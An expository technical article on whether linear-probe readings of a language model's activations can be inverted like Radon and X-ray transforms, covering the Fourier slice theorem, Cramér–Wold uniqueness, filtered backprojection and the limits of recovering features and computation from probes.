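# Recovering a Model's Internal Computation from Linear Probes: The Radon and X-ray Inversion Problem

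## Linear probes and the Radon and X-ray transforms

A linear probe is a weighted sum of numbers inside a neural network. A researcher chooses the weights so that the sum tracks some property of the network's input, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. The Radon transform, which comes from integral geometry and underlies the medical CT scanner, takes a density spread through space and returns the total amount on each line or plane. A probe's outputs, collected over many inputs, form one of the projections that the Radon transform describes. Mathematicians have known for about a century when projections suffice to rebuild an object, so their theory bears on how much of a network's internal computation a set of probes could recover.

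### Activations, features and probes

A neural network, such as a language model, turns input into output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces a new list, which is the layer's activation vector, h, for that input. This vector has d entries, so it is a point in a d-dimensional space, the activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that inputs that activate similar patterns of features are close together in this space. The dimension is usually large. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the main model in *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), is small by current standards but has 28 layers with d = 3,584.

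A language model computes an activation vector at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers must reduce these to one vector per input. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses the vector at the last token of each sentence. The standard probes in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) use the average over all the tokens of the model's answer.

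A feature is a property of the input, such as "the text is a question", whose value the network may store in its activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers also use the word for directions in activation space, entries of a learned dictionary and parts of a circuit, and attributes this to a real disagreement about the right level of analysis. It is simplest to use "feature" only for the property and to refer to directions separately.

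Many researchers assume that networks store features along straight directions, the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) adopts, the activation vector is a sum over m features:

h = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + … + fₘaₘ

The number fᵢ measures how strongly the input shows feature i, and the fixed vector aᵢ gives the direction and strength with which the layer encodes it. Linear probes succeed across many models and concepts, which is part of the evidence for the hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings rather than as a law.

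To fit a probe, a researcher collects N inputs, labels each one yᵢ = 1 if it has the property and yᵢ = 0 if it lacks it, and records the activation vectors hᵢ. The probe consists of a weight vector v and an offset b. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns its output into a probability, qᵢ = σ(v·hᵢ + b). *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality* then chooses v and b to minimise

−(1/N) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ) ] + α‖v‖²

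The first part is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct labels. The second part penalises large weights, at a rate α that the researchers tune on separate data.

The penalty matters because there are often more dimensions than examples. *Confidence Without Cause* used 135 families of physics questions, 70 of them labelled as sensitive to a misleading shortcut, in a space of 3,584 dimensions. With so few points in so many dimensions, some hyperplane will almost always separate the two labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the training examples therefore means very little, so researchers judge a probe on examples left out of training.

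If a probe does well on such examples, this suggests that the network encodes the property, according to *What are They Thinking?* (2026). Researchers first used probes this way on early language models such as BERT, looking for parts of speech and verb tense. They later looked for time, space and truth. Probes are now also used in production. *Relative Representations* describes safety monitoring as a common use, and the acknowledgements of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) thank a Google team for adding probes to live deployments of the Gemini models.

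### A CT scan in the plane

An ordinary X-ray picture projects everything along a ray's path onto the same spot of film, so bone hides whatever lies in front of or behind it. A CT (computerised tomography) scanner avoids this by measuring one thin slice of the body from many angles and computing an image of the slice from the measurements.

Let f(x, y) be the density of the slice at the point (x, y), meaning how strongly the tissue there absorbs X-rays. A narrow beam enters along a line L with intensity I₀ and leaves with intensity I. Each short stretch of tissue removes a fraction of the beam that depends on its density. The surviving fractions multiply, so their logarithms add:

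ln(I₀/I) = ∫ f ds, taken along L

The right-hand side is a line integral, the density added up along the line. If the beam crosses 2 cm of tissue that absorbs at a rate of 0.2 per cm and then 1 cm that absorbs at 0.5 per cm, the integral is 0.9, and about 41% of the beam gets through. Swapping the two tissues would not change the measurement, so a single beam gives the total density along the line but not how it is distributed.

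Shepp and Kruskal (1978), in *Computerized Tomography*, describe how the scanner collects many line integrals. It sends several hundred parallel beams through the slice and records each one separately. It then turns by about one degree and repeats this until the beams cover all directions in the plane. Each parallel set yields one projection, a curve of line integrals plotted against beam position.

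The formula above is slightly wrong for a real machine. Beams have some width, they mix X-rays of different energies, and they contain a limited number of photons, so the counts fluctuate. These errors matter because the density differences in soft tissue are small. In units that give bone a density of about 2, the other tissue in the head ranges from roughly 1.0 to 1.05, and a physician may care about a difference of 0.005.

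### The Radon and X-ray transforms

A unit vector w and a number t define a line in the plane, the set of points h with w·h = t. The line is perpendicular to w, at a signed distance t from the origin. The beams in one parallel set share w and differ only in t.

In d dimensions the same equation describes a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the space around it. The Radon transform of a density p gives the integral of p over every hyperplane:

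Rp(w, t) = ∫ p(h) dm(h), taken over all h with w·h = t

Here dm is ordinary area on the hyperplane (length if d = 2, volume if d = 4). Helgason, in *Radon Transform*, points out that (w, t) and (−w, −t) define the same hyperplane, so half of the directions are enough to cover every hyperplane. For a fixed w, the transform is a function of t alone, Rp(w, ·), called the projection of p in the direction w.

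The X-ray transform integrates p over every line, whatever the dimension of the space. In two dimensions a hyperplane is a line, so the Radon and X-ray transforms coincide. In three dimensions the Radon transform integrates over planes instead, and for d = 3,584 it integrates over hyperplanes of 3,583 dimensions.

The amount of data differs as well. Specifying a hyperplane takes d numbers, d − 1 for the direction w and one for t. Specifying a line takes 2(d − 1), half for its direction and half for its position. Both counts equal 2 in the plane, but they are 3 and 4 in three dimensions, and 3,584 and 7,166 for d = 3,584. The X-ray data also determine the Radon data, because the integrals over parallel lines that fill a hyperplane add up to the integral over the hyperplane.

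The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Tomography* treats the Radon and X-ray transforms as k-plane transforms, which integrate a function over k-dimensional planes in d-dimensional space. The X-ray transform is the case k = 1, and the Radon transform is the case k = d − 1. However, the same encyclopedia's entry *X-ray transform* defines the X-ray transform only in the plane and calls the whole higher-dimensional family the Radon transform.

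In 1917 Johann Radon proved an inversion formula, which recovers a density from its integrals. H. A. Lorentz apparently had the three-dimensional case before 1906, according to an account cited in *Integral geometry and Radon transforms* (2012). In 1936 Harald Cramér and Herman Wold proved that the projections in all directions determine a probability distribution, and in 1938 Fritz John worked out which functions can arise as the data of certain Radon transforms. Allan Cormack knew none of this when he began working on the problem in 1956, after taking a part-time post at a Cape Town hospital. He published in 1963 and 1964 to "virtually no response", as he recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Early Two-Dimensional Reconstruction and Recent Topics Stemming from It* (1979), and learned of Radon, Cramér and Wold only in the early 1970s. By then Godfrey Hounsfield, at the British company EMI, had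 invented the first scanner accurate enough for diagnosis. He and Cormack shared the 1979 Nobel Prize in Medicine. Cormack later said that the transform should bear Lorentz's name, according to a footnote in *Regularization of Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2025).

### A probe's histogram is a Radon projection

For a network, a cloud of activation vectors takes the place of the slice of tissue. We run the network on a large collection of inputs and let p be the density of the resulting points in activation space, so that the integral of p over a region is the share of inputs whose activation vectors fall there.

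For a probe with unit direction w, the inputs that give a reading w·h between t and t + δ are those whose activation vectors lie between two parallel hyperplanes a distance δ apart. The share of such inputs is the integral of p over that slab. Dividing this share by δ and letting δ shrink to zero gives the integral of p over the hyperplane w·h = t, which is Rp(w, t). The probability density of the probe's output is therefore the projection Rp(w, ·).

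Kolouri, Yin and Rohde (2019) observed in *Neural Networks, Hypersurfaces, and Radon Transforms* that the distribution of a linear classifier's output is one slice of the Radon transform of its data. A probe is a linear classifier whose data are activation vectors, so their result applies directly to probes. It holds for random directions as well as fitted ones, and it doesn't depend on the linear representation hypothesis.

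A researcher has N inputs rather than the full density, and so works with a histogram. The number of readings in a bin of width δ, divided by Nδ, estimates the average of Rp(w, ·) over that bin. If 5% of 10,000 independent inputs fall in a bin, the standard error on that share is about 0.2 percentage points, whether d is 2 or 3,584. Estimating p itself in thousands of dimensions would take far more data, which is why Kolouri and colleagues remark that single projections may need fewer samples. The bin width blurs the projection as the width of a scanner's beam does, and a limited number of inputs adds noise as a limited number of photons does.

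A fitted probe's weight vector v rarely has length 1, but v·h + b is w·h, with w = v/‖v‖, scaled by ‖v‖ and shifted by b. Applying the logistic function loses no information either, because it is invertible. Kolouri and colleagues prove that, for any invertible function of this kind, the distribution of the output and the Radon slice determine each other. A function such as ReLU, which sets every negative number to zero, would merge all the negative readings. Recording only the probe's yes-or-no classifications loses even more information, because it leaves a histogram with two bins.

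The comparison with CT has limits. p depends on the inputs as well as the network, whereas a patient's head has one density. The same layer gives a different p for French contracts than for Python code, and averaging over tokens instead of taking the last one also changes p. In addition, a CT scanner measures at evenly spaced angles, while the directions of fitted probes depend on which properties researchers had labels for.

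The geometry is also flat only in activation space. The inputs that give a probe the same reading usually form a curved surface, because the layers between the input and the probe are nonlinear. A generalised Radon transform integrates over curved surfaces, but Kolouri and colleagues caution that particular networks may not satisfy its conditions, including invertibility.

Several probes together give finer projections if the researcher records their readings jointly for each input. With d − 1 probes in orthogonal directions, each reading confines h to a hyperplane, and the d − 1 hyperplanes meet in a line. The joint density of the readings is then the integral of p along that line, which is a value of the X-ray transform. Directions that are independent but not orthogonal change the density only by a constant factor. In general, a joint histogram of j probes corresponds to integrals over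 flat sets of dimension d − j. An ordinary X-ray film of a body is the case d = 3, j = 2, where the position on the film supplies two readings and the exposure there gives the total along the ray.

The X-ray end of this range is infeasible for a language model. With d = 3,584 and only two bins per probe, the joint histogram of d − 1 probes would have 2³⁵⁸³ cells, nearly all of them empty. In practice, people can fill only histograms of one probe or a few. Each value in a single probe's histogram sums the density over 3,583 dimensions rather than along a single line.

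### Four points and two directions

This example has a layer with two neurons (d = 2) and four inputs, A, B, C and D. One probe reads the first coordinate, with w₁ = (1, 0), and another reads the second, with w₂ = (0, 1).

| Input | h | w₁·h | w₂·h |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| D | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |

For isolated points, the integrals become counts. The first probe's histogram has two inputs at 0, one at 1 and one at 2, which match the number of points on the vertical lines at those positions. The second has two at 0 and two at 1, which match the number of points on two horizontal lines. Because the points lie in the plane, each histogram is both a Radon projection and an X-ray projection.

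Anyone who has the whole table can read each point off its row. The two histograms alone don't show which first coordinate goes with which second coordinate. Moving C to (1, 0) and D to (2, 1) leaves both histograms unchanged, and in total four different arrangements of four points fit them. A third probe along the diagonal, w₃ = (1, 1)/√2, identifies the arrangement in this case. Multiplied by √2, its readings are 0, 1, 2 and 2 for the original points and 0, 1, 1 and 3 after the move, and the other two arrangements each give a different set of readings.

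## Four things that probe readings might determine

Recovering what is inside a network from probe readings could mean recovering any of these:

- the activation vector h for one input
- the density p of activation vectors over many inputs
- the features that the layer stores, with their representation vectors
- the function that the later layers compute from h

These four things require different data, and success with one doesn't guarantee success with another. They are easy to confuse because the same probes are relevant to all of them.

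Activations and features are especially easy to confuse. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as any function that assigns a number to a text, so a feature exists whether or not a model represents it. Under the linear representation hypothesis, h = Af, where f lists the feature values and the columns of A are the representation vectors aᵢ. A researcher can know the activation h exactly without knowing A or f. Even if A is known, the equation has infinitely many solutions f when the layer stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition).

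"Inversion" also has a different meaning in this field. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, almost surely give different hidden states to different prompts. Its algorithm recovers the prompt one token at a time, by trying candidate tokens until the hidden state matches. This recovers text from activations, whereas the problem for probes is to recover activations from projections. But if h determines the text, it also determines every property of the text, including properties that the model never uses. So we have to ask which features the layer stores and along which directions, not just whether h contains the information.

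### Recovering one activation vector

Suppose that n probes read the same input and we keep their readings together. Let the probe directions be the rows of an n × d matrix W, and let r be the list of readings. Then

r = Wh

which is n linear equations in d unknowns. If n = d and the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, W has an inverse and h = W⁻¹r.

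For example, take d = 2, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose both readings are 2. The first equation gives h₁ = 2. The second is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8h₂ = 2, so h₂ = 1.

Any d independent directions are enough, including random ones. They need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. If a fitted probe outputs a probability, we first undo the logistic function, subtract the offset and rescale.

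We do have to know the directions, because without them the readings give h only up to an unknown linear map. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes a natural case. A language model's last step multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary, so each token's score is a linear reading of that state. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, whose logarithms differ from the scores only by a constant shared by all tokens. Subtracting the log-probability of one reference token from the others removes this constant. Nazir and colleagues prove that d of the resulting numbers equal the hidden state multiplied by a d × d matrix. If that matrix has full rank, the numbers contain all the information in the state.

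With fewer than d probes, W sends some nonzero vectors u to zero, so h and h + u give identical readings. A hundred independent probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with d = 3,584, would leave 3,484 dimensions unmeasured. The pseudoinverse of W, a standard substitute for the missing inverse, gives the shortest vector that fits the readings, which sets the unmeasured part to zero by assumption.

Fewer probes can suffice if the activations themselves stay within a smaller subspace. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show this for image classifiers. They studied systems that turn a classifier's activations into scores for human concepts, such as "striped", and then predict the class from the scores alone. Suppose that every activation vector lies in a subspace of dimension s, and let the columns of the d × s matrix U be an orthonormal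 basis for it. If the n directions are random and n is at least s, then

h = U(WU)†r

where † denotes the pseudoinverse. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concept directions with random ones and trained a new classifier on the scores. On CIFAR-100, a standard image benchmark, adding random directions lowered the error in reconstructing h and brought accuracy towards that of the original classifier. Systems with real concepts did only slightly better than random directions. One catch is that the formula requires U, and the obvious way to find U is to examine complete activation vectors. Someone who had only the readings would have to get it from elsewhere.

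These results also show that recovering h implies little about features, since meaningless readings can carry all the information in h. Readings with meaningful names can also preserve information without accurately measuring the concepts they name. In one experiment on synthetic images of shapes, Schmalwasser and colleagues trained concept probes on images that looked quite different from the test images. A classifier trained on the probes' scores identified essentially every object, but when they applied the correct rule for identifying objects from concepts to the same scores, accuracy was 21%.

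### Probes that are nearly parallel

Exact readings from independent probes always determine h, but readings with errors may determine it badly. Let two unit probes in the plane be an angle θ apart, one on each side of the first axis:

w₁ = (cos(θ/2), sin(θ/2)) and w₂ = (cos(θ/2), −sin(θ/2))

Solving for h gives

h₁ = (r₁ + r₂) / (2 cos(θ/2))

h₂ = (r₁ − r₂) / (2 sin(θ/2))

For θ = 1°, the denominator of h₂ is about 0.0175. If one reading is 0.01 too high and the other 0.01 too low, h₂ is off by about 1.15. If both are 0.01 too high, the errors cancel in h₂, and h₁ is off by only 0.01. The probes therefore measure the component along their shared direction much more accurately than the component along the direction in which they differ.

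In general, the amount by which noise can grow depends on the singular values of W, which are the factors by which W stretches or shrinks vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. Here they are √2 cos(θ/2) and √2 sin(θ/2), or about 1.414 and 0.0123 when the probes are one degree apart. Inverting W divides by these factors, so noise can grow by up to 1/0.0123, or about 81 times. At ten degrees it can grow by up to about 8 times, and for perpendicular probes both singular values are 1, so it doesn't grow.

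Nazir and colleagues seem to have run into this problem in practice. Their method worked better with a random set of d + 100 tokens than with the first d tokens in the vocabulary. They think this is probably because some of the first d tokens have almost linearly dependent directions. Adding probes is a sensible remedy, because an extra row never lowers the smallest singular value of W.

### Paired readings and separate histograms

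Paired readings from d linearly independent probes also give the distribution of activations, so we don't need to invert a Radon transform. We apply W⁻¹ to the readings for each of the N inputs and get N complete activation vectors, which are a sample from p. If g is the joint density of the readings, then p(h) = |det W| g(Wh).

The Radon problem arises when someone pools each probe's readings into a separate histogram, or when there are fewer than d independent probes. Kolouri and colleagues make the same distinction when they say they are interested in the distribution of a unit's outputs rather than its individual responses.

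The earlier example of histograms that lose the pairing had four points, but two are enough:

| | {(1, 1), (−1, −1)} | {(1, −1), (−1, 1)} |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram on the first axis | one at −1, one at 1 | one at −1, one at 1 |
| Histogram on the second axis | one at −1, one at 1 | one at −1, one at 1 |
| Paired readings | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) |
| Histogram at 45 degrees | one at −√2, one at √2 | two at 0 |

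Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for questions and −1 for statements, and the second is 1 for French and −1 for English. The dataset on the left has a French question and an English statement, while the one on the right has an English question and a French statement. In both cases, the histograms on the axes show that half the texts are questions and half are French, but not whether the questions are the French texts.

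Any third direction that isn't along one of the axes would distinguish the two datasets, not only the one at 45 degrees. At an angle φ from the first axis, the readings are ±(cos φ + sin φ) for the left dataset and ±(cos φ − sin φ) for the right, which differ in size. But near-parallel probes are a problem here too, because at φ = 1° the readings are about ±1.017 and ±0.982, and a little noise would hide the difference.

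The four points are the corners of a square, split into opposite pairs. Alpers and Larman (2014), in *The smallest sets of points not determined by their X-rays*, give the same construction as the smallest example for two directions. They also reproduce a short proof of a theorem of Alfréd Rényi, which implies that three different directions are enough to determine two points in the plane. Suppose two different pairs of points had equal histograms in three directions. Some point is in one pair but not the other. In each direction, the line of constant reading through that point must also contain a point of the other pair. Any two of these lines meet only at the original point, so the other pair would need a separate point on each of the three lines, but it has only two points.

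### Existing work on language models

Computing w·h requires h, so a researcher with full access to a model can usually just keep the activation vectors. For example, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, ran web documents through two Llama models (d = 2,048 and d = 4,096) and used one billion activation vectors to train diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into new samples from a distribution. The longest training run took 5.6 days on a single GPU.

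Luo and colleagues then compared generated activations with real ones using the Fréchet distance, which depends only on their means and covariances. For the smaller Llama model, their best result was 0.53, compared with 0.22 between two sets of real activations. Different densities can have the same mean and covariance, so this is a fairly weak test of whether they learned p. They also added noise to real activations from the larger model, used the diffusion model to remove it, and put the results back into the language model. The language model's prediction loss rose by about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few directions in a learned dictionary.

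Radon inversion would matter more to someone who had only the histograms, such as an outside auditor who received summaries of a company's probe scores. As of December 2026, no published work appears to reconstruct a language model's activation density from separate projections. Kolouri and colleagues state the inversion formula, but their illustrations use simple two-dimensional data.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) introduced a well-known method called "linear artificial tomography", modelled on neuroimaging. They give a model texts that vary in some concept, record its activations, and fit a direction that tracks the concept. This is usually the first principal component of the differences between pairs of activation vectors, meaning the direction along which those differences vary most. The reading is the dot product of a new activation vector with this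 direction. The method therefore produces probes, but Zou and colleagues don't combine the probes' readings to reconstruct h or p.

### The tomographic argument

The case for recovering a network's computation from separate histograms needs four premises:

1. The histogram of each probe's readings is a projection of p.
2. Enough projections determine p.
3. p determines the features and their representation vectors.
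4. The features determine what the later layers compute.

If all of these are true, a large enough set of histograms determines the computation. Someone with complete activation vectors can skip the first two, as Luo and colleagues did, but still needs the last two. So if the argument fails at features or computation, better tomography would not fix it.

A histogram of probe readings is not a projection of p if the probe's output has passed through a function that merges different readings, such as a yes-or-no threshold. Histograms collected from different kinds of text may also not be projections of the same p. If one team runs a probe for French on news articles and another runs a probe for questions on forum posts, each histogram is a projection of some density, but the densities differ, and there may be no single p that fits both. A CT scan has the same problem when the patient moves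 between exposures. Kolouri and colleagues show that the readings of N inputs are an exact projection of the cloud of N points, even when N is small, though a small sample may be a poor guide to p.

Cramér and Wold proved that projections in all directions determine p, but nobody can fit infinitely many probes. Alpers and Gritzmann (2018) survey the finite case in *On the Reconstruction of Static and Dynamic Discrete Structures*. For any finite list of directions with whole-number coordinates, there are different sets of whole-number points that have the same X-rays in every direction on the list. The difference between two such sets is called a ghost, and it cannot be recovered from the data.

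Prior knowledge can change the answer. Suppose we know that both coordinates of every point are whole numbers, and we measure h₁ + √2h₂. A reading of 3 + 2√2 can then come only from the point (3, 2), because √2 is irrational, so a single histogram identifies every point. This is the idea behind a uniqueness theorem that Alpers and Gritzmann state for lattice points. This approach needs exact readings, because different points can give readings that are arbitrarily close together. The premise is generally false for a finite set of probes, but it could be true given the right assumptions about p and accurate enough data.

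A basic difficulty in going from p to features is that p describes where activation vectors fall but not which inputs they came from. If questions and statements are equally common, a network that sends questions to (1, 1) and statements to (−1, −1) has the same p as one that does the reverse. At best, then, p could determine the representation vectors and how often each combination of feature values occurs. To find out what the features mean, we would have to look at the inputs.

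Even the representation vectors may not be unique. If p is a round Gaussian cloud in the plane, two independent Gaussian features along the axes would produce it, and so would two along the diagonals. No amount of data on p would distinguish the two pairs. If only a few features are active on each input, p has more structure and we have more hope of finding the right directions.

Sparse autoencoders rely on this hope. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines their output as determined by the data when independent training runs on infinite data would give approximately the same dictionary and coefficients, apart from the order and signs of the directions. Actual training runs fall well short of this. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights. For a dictionary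 of about 131,000 directions, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

The disagreement may be less serious than that number makes it look. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that reappear across seeds carry most of the signal for reconstructing activations and predicting text. The other features have little effect individually and seem to reflect low-dimensional subspaces that every run recovers but divides up differently. If so, p might determine the subspaces but not the individual features inside them.

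All these autoencoders learn from complete activation vectors, so missing projections can't explain why their results differ. Imperfect training might, because two runs can end up with different dictionaries even if only one dictionary is best for p. Unstable results therefore don't prove that the premise is false. The design of the autoencoders may also contribute. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* notes that most of them allow only positive coefficients, so a feature that takes both positive and negative values needs two nearly opposite directions. Such pairs are a known obstacle to identifying a dictionary.

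The step from features to computation could fail even if we knew every feature perfectly. In the dataset {(1, 1), (−1, −1)}, with one feature stored in each coordinate, the coordinates h₁ and h₂ are equal on every input, so a later neuron that copies h₁ gives the same outputs as one that copies h₂. The neurons differ only at points such as (1, −1), which never occur in the data. To tell them apart, a researcher needs either the weights of the later layers or an intervention that sets the activations to new values. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) makes the general point that finding a readable concept partway through a model does not prove that the later computation depends on it.

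A researcher who has the weights can run the later layers on any activations but still needs an explanation of the function they compute, and there may be more than one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several circuits, or parts of a network, reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed causal tests of whether their internal steps matched the network's. If "what the later layers compute" means the one correct explanation, these results count against the premise, because even full access to the network was not enough to identify a single explanation. The paper also raises a more pragmatic standard, on which an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or allow people to manipulate it. The premise is easier to defend on that standard, since several explanations could meet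 it.

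## Reconstruction from every direction, and its sensitivity to noise

The tomographic argument assumes that enough projections determine p. This is true if we have a projection in every direction, and the short proof also leads to a formula for computing p. But the formula magnifies errors in the data. The magnification is modest in the plane, which is why CT works, but enormous in a space with thousands of dimensions.

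### The Fourier slice theorem

The Fourier transform describes a density as a sum of waves. In d dimensions it is

p̂(ξ) = ∫ p(h) e^(−iξ·h) dh

where i is the square root of −1. The vector ξ points in the direction along which the wave varies, and its length is the wave's frequency. Low frequencies carry the broad shape of p, and high frequencies carry its fine detail. If we know p̂ at every ξ, the inverse transform gives us p:

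p(h) = (2π)^(−d) ∫ p̂(ξ) e^(iξ·h) dξ

We can also take the one-dimensional Fourier transform of a single projection:

P(w, ω) = ∫ Rp(w, t) e^(−iωt) dt

The Fourier slice theorem is the equation P(w, ω) = p̂(ωw). In words, the transform of the projection in direction w equals the transform of the whole density along the line through the origin in direction w. To prove it, we substitute the definition of Rp:

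P(w, ω) = ∫ [ ∫ p(h) dm(h), taken over w·h = t ] e^(−iωt) dt

= ∫ p(h) e^(−iω w·h) dh

= p̂(ωw)

The second line holds because t equals w·h on each hyperplane, and each point in the space lies on the hyperplane for exactly one value of t.

The datasets {(1, 1), (−1, −1)} and {(1, −1), (−1, 1)}, which have the same histograms on both axes, illustrate the theorem. Averaging e^(−iξ·h) over the two points gives cos(ξ₁ + ξ₂) for the first dataset and cos(ξ₁ − ξ₂) for the second. Both equal cos ξ₁ when ξ₂ = 0 and cos ξ₂ when ξ₁ = 0, so probes along the axes can't distinguish the datasets. On the diagonal, where ξ = ω(1, 1)/√2, the first transform is cos(√2 ω) and the second is 1 at every frequency. These are the transforms of the histograms at 45 degrees, where the first dataset has readings at ±√2 and the second has both readings at 0.

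The joint density of j probe readings gives p̂ on the whole j-dimensional subspace that the probe directions span. This follows from a version of the theorem for integrals over flat sets of any dimension, which Terzioglu (2026) proves by the same argument in *Mapping estimates for the k-plane transform in Sobolev, Besov, and Triebel–Lizorkin Spaces*.

### Why all the projections determine the density

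Any nonzero ξ equals ωw, where ω is its length and w is the unit vector in its direction, so the projection in direction w gives us p̂(ξ). The projections in all directions therefore determine p̂ everywhere, which determines p. Radon proved this uniqueness result for functions.

Cramér and Wold's theorem is the same result for probability distributions. It is more general because a distribution need not have a density. The activation vectors of N inputs, for instance, are N isolated points. The proof uses the characteristic function

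φ(ξ) = E[e^(iξ·h)]

where E means the average over the distribution. This average exists for every probability distribution. For a probe with reading r = w·h, the characteristic function of the reading is

E[e^(iωr)] = E[e^(i(ωw)·h)] = φ(ωw)

If two distributions have the same projections in every direction, their characteristic functions agree at every ωw, and therefore at every ξ. Distributions with the same characteristic function are identical, so the theorem follows.

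Boman and Lindskog (2018), in *Support theorems for the Radon transform and Cramér-Wold theorems*, point out that uniqueness theorems for the Radon transform are equivalent to Cramér-Wold theorems. Lyons and Zumbrun (2016), in *A Calculus Proof of the Cramér-Wold Theorem*, credit Rényi with making the connection in 1952, sixteen years after Cramér and Wold published their theorem.

Lyons and Zumbrun state the theorem in terms of half-spaces, the regions on one side of a hyperplane. The share of inputs in a half-space is the share for which a probe's reading exceeds some threshold. So an auditor could determine p from the pass rates of yes-or-no probes alone, given those rates for every direction and every threshold. As we saw, a single threshold per probe gives much less information.

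Their proof avoids Fourier transforms. The half-space values determine the average distance from any point to the distribution. The proof then uses the Laplacian, which is the sum of the second derivatives along each axis. When the number of dimensions d is odd, applying the Laplacian (d + 1)/2 times to the average distance recovers the distribution, up to a constant factor. When d is even, they treat the space as part of one with d + 1 dimensions. For d = 4,096, the width of the larger Llama model in Luo and colleagues' work, this means applying the Laplacian 2,049 times, or taking 4,098 derivatives, which is fine in a proof but hopeless with measured data.

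### Filtered backprojection

Radon's formula recovers the density at one point Q of the plane at a time. Let F(q) be the average of the line integrals over all lines at distance q from Q. Then

p(Q) = −(1/π) ∫ dF(q)/q, taken from q = 0 to ∞

Shepp and Kruskal complain that some pure mathematicians think a formula like this completely solves the problem. A scanner measures a limited set of lines, and for most points Q, hardly any of those lines are exactly the same distance from Q, so we can't estimate F(q) well. Dividing by q also causes difficulty when q is near zero.

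Scanners instead use a method based on the Fourier slice theorem. We start from the inverse transform in the plane:

p(h) = (1/4π²) ∫ p̂(ξ) e^(iξ·h) dξ

We then change to polar coordinates, ξ = ωw, where w is the unit vector at angle θ. If θ runs from 0 to π and ω takes both positive and negative values, we cover the plane once. A small patch of the plane has area |ω| dω dθ, so

p(h) = (1/4π²) ∫∫ p̂(ωw) e^(iω w·h) |ω| dω dθ

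The slice theorem allows us to replace p̂(ωw) by P(w, ω), which we can compute from the projection. Grouping the terms that involve ω gives a two-step recipe. First, filter each projection:

g(w, t) = (1/2π) ∫ |ω| P(w, ω) e^(iωt) dω

Second, for each point h, add up the filtered values at the positions where h projects:

p(h) = (1/2π) ∫ g(w, w·h) dθ, taken from θ = 0 to π

The second step is backprojection, which adds the value g(w, t) to every point on the line w·h = t, for every line. The method is called filtered backprojection because we multiplied by |ω| first.

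It is tempting to skip the filter and backproject the raw projections. Consider a density concentrated at a single point. Each projection is a spike, and backprojecting it draws a line through the point. The lines from all directions cross there, but they also cover the rest of the plane, with a density of 1/r at distance r. Every point of a general density acquires the same halo, so plain backprojection gives

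b(h) = ∫ p(h′)/‖h − h′‖ dh′

which is a blurred version of p. In terms of frequencies, the blur multiplies p̂(ξ) by 2π/‖ξ‖. The slices of p̂ are like the spokes of a wheel, crowded near the hub and sparse near the rim, so adding them up without any weighting counts the low frequencies too heavily. The factor |ω| corrects this exactly.

Shepp and Kruskal tried plain backprojection on a simulated head made of 11 ellipses, using exact integrals along 128 lines in each of 64 directions. The reconstruction was poor even though the data had no noise. Engineers had built devices on this principle before CT, without much success.

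The derivation works in any dimension. The only change is that polar coordinates in d dimensions produce a factor of |ω|^(d−1), so we multiply P(w, ω) by |ω|^(d−1) before backprojecting. Sonoda and Murata (2015), in *Neural Network with Unbounded Activation Functions is Universal Approximator*, give the general formula, which in the notation used here is

p(h) = ½ (2π)^(1−d) ∫ g(w, w·h) dw, taken over all unit vectors w

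Multiplying a transform by iω differentiates the function, so this filter takes d − 1 derivatives of each projection with respect to t. When d is odd, the filter does nothing else except possibly change the sign. In three dimensions, g is minus the second derivative of the projection. For odd d, the value of p at a point therefore depends only on hyperplanes through or very near that point. When d is even, the filter also includes a Hilbert transform, which mixes in values from every t, so the value of p depends on distant hyperplanes too.

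For an activation space with d = 4,096, we could not store p on a full grid, since even two values per axis would give 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ grid points. We could instead use the formula to compute p at a single chosen point, but we would still have to differentiate each histogram 4,095 times.

### Ill-posedness

Jacques Hadamard called a problem well-posed if a solution exists for all data, the solution is unique, and it depends continuously on the data (Kirisits, Mejri and colleagues, 2025, *Regularization Methods for Nonlinear Inverse Problems*). The last condition means that small enough errors in the data cause only small errors in the solution. A problem that fails any of the three conditions is ill-posed.

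With projections in every direction, uniqueness holds by the theorems of Radon and of Cramér and Wold.

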